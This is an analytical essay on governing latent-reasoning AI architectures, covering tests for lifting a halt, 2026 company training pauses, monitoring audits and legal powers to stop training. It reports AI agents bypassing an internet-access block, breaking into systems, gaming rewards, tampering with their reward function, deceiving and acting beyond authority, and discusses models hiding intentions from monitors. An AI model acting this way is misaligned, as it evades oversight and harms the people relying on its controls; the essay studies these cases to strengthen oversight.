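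Requiring a working tool before development resumes would partly address this problem, because a developer that wanted the efficiency of latent reasoning would have to invest in reading it. But the developer would also have a reason to declare a weak tool good enough, so the test has to be hard to pass without real progress.

### A test for resuming

Hubinger's sabotage test is a sensible starting point, with the new tool replacing text monitoring. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 sabotage attempts by an ordinary model and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. On tasks that need long plans, the tool should catch at least 90% of attempts by an equally capable latent-reasoning model and wrongly flag no more than 2% of honest runs. The ordinary model should be a fixed reference from before the halt, because text monitoring is getting weaker and a tool that only matched the latest monitor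 might not catch much.

A sabotage test covers only the behaviour that testers know to look for, so the developer should also have to pass a blind audit. An outside team would implant different hidden aims in some copies of the model and leave others clean. The auditors would not know which were which or see the training data, and accusing a clean copy would count against them. The audit needs many copies, because twenty successes in a row would still be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 14%. Bringing that figure below 5% takes about 60 successes in a row. An auditor that finds one motive in 12% to 15% of attempts falls far short of this standard.

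Testers should also confirm that the tool reads the reasoning itself and not something that accompanies it. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) starts from the idea that if latent vectors carry a model's reasoning, targeted changes to them should change its output. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise alter single steps in Coconut and CODI, because probes alone mostly reveal correlations. If the tool indicates that a model plans to delete a file, editing that part of the vector should change what the model does. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* adds another check, running the same probes on a base model with no training in latent reasoning. If the probes find the same "reasoning" there, they are picking up something other than latent reasoning.

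The developer must not have trained the model against the tool, even indirectly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted. Words such as "honest" then appeared more often in the lens readings even without an interruption, and the model's dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing those representations raised the score back to 0.22, so in this case the better readings reflected better behaviour. But the experiment also shows that training on text alone can change what the lens displays, and another kind of training might improve the readings without improving the behaviour. The final test should therefore include at least one tool that played no part in developing the model.

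The test should use the same tools and compute budget as daily monitoring, so it matters how much compute each tool needs. At 500 tokens per description, reading 1,000 latent steps at a single layer would take 500,000 tokens. A developer would probably run a lens or probe that needs little compute on everything and save the autoencoder for suspicious cases. The test would then have to measure how much the two stages catch together, accounting for cases the first stage fails to pass on.

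A pass should lift the halt only for the tested design, up to the tested number of latent steps and a modest increase in size. The developer would repeat the test after reinforcement learning and again at the next size. The rule also needs a review date, because without one the temporary halt would become a permanent ban by default if no tool ever passed.

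## Pauses that have happened and how an architecture rule could be checked

A test for when to resume matters only if companies stop first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work more than once. Most of what outsiders know about these halts comes from the companies' own announcements.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
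| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments and accidental training on chains of thought | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | New certification for every repaired environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models broke into real systems during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for training, with some environments still paused on 31 August | New monitoring, plus manual review in some cases |
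| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible "Critical" cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, with no end date announced for the largest run | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around a block on internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Until 1 October | A confirmed fix and further security testing |
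| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more actions beyond its authority | The public release | No new date for that version | Further training of the underlying model |

None of these halts began because of a model's architecture. OpenAI didn't mention architecture when it announced the August pause, although the report that Astra used recurrent depth came out only two weeks later.

Anthropic's April freeze is the closest precedent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments (tasks and their scoring systems) faster than it could check them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software behind the environments, added safeguards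 against accidental training on the chain of thought, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

A threat to readable reasoning helped cause one halt. But the threat came from a mistake that Anthropic had strong reasons to fix, and fixing it didn't require anyone to give up a more efficient design.

### How the halts worked

The August pause is the best evidence that a trigger written in advance can work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to pause development once a model reached the Critical level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. On 7 August, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that level, so it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter security controls.

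It is hard to say how much the framework contributed, because the Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the attack first among the reasons for urgency.

A failed assumption in OpenAI's safety case triggered the September pause. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent reached a public chatbot anyway. OpenAI stopped the run, decided never to resume training that model, and then paused similar work on its other most capable models.

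This is a useful precedent for readable reasoning. If a safety case assumes that a monitor can follow a model's plans, a measured loss of monitorability breaks that assumption in the same way. But an agent on the internet sets off an alarm at a particular moment, whereas monitorability may decline over several models with no single event that forces a decision.

OpenAI was slow to stop the run even after an alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August the company had described a 30-minute limit for resolving its highest-priority alerts. If this alert was one of those, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

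OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident, so the wider pause that followed was probably shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

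A company can meet a condition like that in days, since it knows what a repaired network looks like. The condition for lifting a ban on latent reasoning would be much harder to meet, because it depends on tools that researchers haven't developed yet.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the new version was better at finishing complex tasks, which shows that the company will give up some usefulness for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

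OpenAI still planned to keep the base architecture and apply more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The companies have discarded training work before. Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident. Giving up an architecture that several future models depend on would be a far greater loss, and these cases don't show whether a company would do it.

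### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It dropped that commitment when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two months later it froze its training environments anyway, and it paused some of them again that summer.

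The lack of a pledge evidently didn't prevent these halts. But they required fairly little sacrifice, and they helped Anthropic's own work, because faulty environments produce worse models. To see how much worse, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. A company doesn't need a pledge to stop doing something that damages its product, so a pledge matters more when the risky option makes the product better, as latent reasoning might.

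Voluntary halts also leave outsiders dependent on what a company chooses to announce. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In the same post, it described the April freeze, which had begun more than four months earlier.

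### A design that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can at least see where large-scale training might take place. A big computing cluster fills whole buildings, draws as much electricity as a town and contains chips that only a few companies can make. Outsiders can use satellite images and sales records to estimate roughly how much computing power a developer has, but not to find out what the developer is doing with it.

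An architecture leaves no such trace. Running the same layers ten times instead of once may take a few lines of code, and it doesn't change how the data center looks from above. A customer who times the answers can't identify the extra loops either, because smaller chips, busier servers and longer hidden reasoning also slow a model down. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a rival could copy a successful design much faster than it could build a new cluster.

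Asking the companies has partly worked. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored them. Cotra, who helped run the project, reports in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that METR asked about architectures that let models think in neuralese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use them.

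The report about Astra came out around six months later. It shows how little a yes-or-no answer establishes, since a company could double or triple the hidden depth of its models and still truthfully say no. OpenAI's answer may still have been true, because OpenAI denies that Astra is a neuralese model, and Astra may not have been among the models the answer covered.

Cotra also reports that METR had to justify in advance why each question was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, which ruled out open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and each company could redact anything it wanted. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had similar limits. METR received the raw chain of thought and updated answers to its questionnaire, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval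 for the text it published (METR, 2026).

### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the news about Astra, Redwood Research published a scheme for checking architectures without revealing them. Under the scheme, companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, let outsiders review the evidence on monitorability, and publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning.

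The depth reports would cover all models near the frontier, including prototypes the company never intends to sell. Ideally, each report would give the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of the models that staff use most. The company would publish its method and also apply it to open-weight models, so that it could state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which anyone can calculate.

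In a hypothetical example, a company might report that its main internal model has 1.2 times the depth of a named open model, and its deepest prototype 9 times. A regulator would then know to ask about the prototype. A rival would learn that the company is trying a much deeper model, but not whether the extra depth comes from loops, added layers or vectors fed back between tokens.

Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's resembles such a report. But GPT-4's depth is secret, nobody outside the company verified the claim, and the comparison did not cover every prototype. Redwood's version would fix all three problems while revealing only slightly more about the design.

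The outside evaluator might not have to see the architecture either. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, provided employees can also report a false statement to the evaluator. Many engineers know how a company's main models work, so hiding a false statement would require many people to keep quiet. The method is less reliable for a prototype that only a small team knows about. It also depends on employees feeling safe to speak, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them feel less safe.

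Reading the code would be a stronger check, and OpenAI has already allowed something close to it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot between 21 July and 11 August in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact.

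An evaluator visiting on similar terms could compare a depth calculation with the code. The evaluator would still need records of how the company runs its models, because the number of loops can be a setting. They would also need to be free to publish at least the resulting figure.

Depth alone doesn't show whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, so Redwood also wants regular reviews of monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the company's unredacted test results and run their own experiments. In one suggested experiment, they would train the model to repeat some real examples of misbehaviour without revealing its intentions in the chain of thought, then check whether it had also learned to conceal other kinds of misbehaviour. If it had, a little accidental training of this sort could weaken monitoring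 for many kinds of misbehaviour.

The company would also have to publish any later changes to its architecture policy. If OpenAI had published such a policy before it trained Astra, outsiders could have compared the reported looping with it instead of arguing about an informal norm.

Redwood concedes that its scheme would expose some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies this. The scheme would supply the facts a stopping rule needs, which are now scarce, though it wouldn't itself require anyone to stop. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should first help produce evidence and publish it. A depth figure with a public method is one of the few claims about latent reasoning precise enough to test in this way.

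### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreements with the four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which can include source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems.

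That would be enough to check an architecture, but none of the four is assigned to do this. Apollo is examining subversion, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal states of models in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares thezvi's account of the terms with Redwood's scheme.

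| | Redwood's proposal | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Verified depth reports | Outside the four assessors' main tasks |
| Monitorability | Experts check all results and run their own tests | Apollo assesses whether the reasoning behind subversion is detectable. A broader METR test of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Internal models | All that are close to the frontier | Selected models and one large training run |
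| Interviews with staff | Can serve as the basis for verification | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Timing | About every six months | Pilots, including six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Findings public, trade secrets redacted | Varies. Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

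The restriction on interviews would seriously hinder Redwood's method. If an engineer told Apollo that a prototype ran 20 loops, Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word alone. It could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would at least know that a gap existed.

Critics mainly complain that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. thezvi adds that assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The lack of compliance checks matters a lot for an architecture rule, because someone would have to check that companies follow it. Mikita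 Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised far more.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, provides a standard for comparison. Its conditions for evaluators include access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, private conversations with relevant staff, editorial control, protection from retaliation, and having no other significant business with the company. Goodfire may not meet the last condition, since thezvi thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI.

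OpenAI, however, has a reasonable worry about protecting its secrets. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and an evaluator who works for several developers will see each one's secrets. The letter allows time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property. A compromise seems fairly easy for an architecture rule: the evaluator can see the design but publish only the depth and whether the company complied.

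### Who could order a stop

An evaluator can report a breach but can't halt a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so it doesn't solve this. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. If an assessor found that a new architecture had made monitoring useless, the company would still decide what to do.

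The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the architecture and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can evaluate a model, ask for its source code, and under Article 93 ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. European officials could therefore examine a design that the developer keeps secret from everyone else. But the powers to restrict or recall are better suited to a model on the European market than to a prototype that an American company uses only internally.

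The accompanying Code of Practice lists ways of achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of emerging safety measures. Developers can choose whether to use them, and losing that transparency does not automatically trigger a halt.

Two US states have taken OpenAI to court. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports. California has sued over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. Both cases concern harm or the absence of checks, and the courts could take a long time to decide them.

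A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had been promoting privately, would create a dedicated power to stop training. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes its terms. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator's view. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

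Such a law would be almost useless against latent reasoning. A developer that can no longer read its model's plans has lost evidence about the danger, but that loss is not evidence that harm is imminent. The government would have to explain what the model was about to do, which nobody could tell. Forty-five days is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, but probably too short to redesign, retrain and retest a large model.

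The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Another clause lists powers that states would lose, including the power to halt a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But the leaked text doesn't connect that clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep this power. Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take that power away.

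He accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving a hostile administration broad discretion. He would instead let state attorneys general petition the same court, so that one official's inaction could not block every case. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state law, but Wiblin says its planned changes would not let states halt training themselves.

A better law for an architecture rule would move the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Before training a large model with unbounded recurrence, a developer would need to get approval and show that overseers could still detect misconduct. The regulator would not have to predict a catastrophe, and a prohibited design would not go ahead just because a court order had expired.

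### Competition and Plan A

Any such rule has to account for competition, because a company that gives up an efficient architecture wants to know that its rivals have done the same. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, but that "neither is stopping." Both companies prefer the word "pacing" and have backed a joint letter on the subject. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the industry, and says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible.

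Depth reports could help with this, because a verified low figure would reassure rivals. Pachocki's unverified figure for Astra was an attempt to do that. A high figure could have the opposite effect, because every competitor would learn that a deeper design works well enough to scale up. It would therefore be safer to agree on a limit before the reports show who is ahead.

Countries face the same problem and trust each other even less. *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier development together, so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners. Its central mechanism, as Cotra summarises it, is total research transparency. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Anyone could also run any experiment that a researcher inside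 a company could run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

Under those terms, an architecture rule would be almost trivial to check, because researchers at rival companies could read the code and have the expertise and motive to find a violation. The rule would not need a perfect definition, because outsiders could object to a design that followed the wording but defeated the purpose. They could also notice things nobody had thought to ask about, which METR's questionnaire could not reveal.

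Cotra likes the idea of total transparency, but writes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. An architecture rule alone wouldn't require total transparency. If both countries accepted a common method, inspectors could verify depth and the settings a developer actually uses, while data and most training techniques stayed secret. Each side would still have to trust that the other had declared all its large prototypes.

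Open-weight developers release their models for anyone to download, so their architectures are easy to check, and researchers have already calculated the depth of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Stopping these developers is much harder than checking them, whereas checking is usually the harder part. A rule would have to apply before release, because once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, and a user could fine-tune a looped model to run more loops than its developer intended. A successful open model that reasoned in vectors would also give every other developer a working design to copy.
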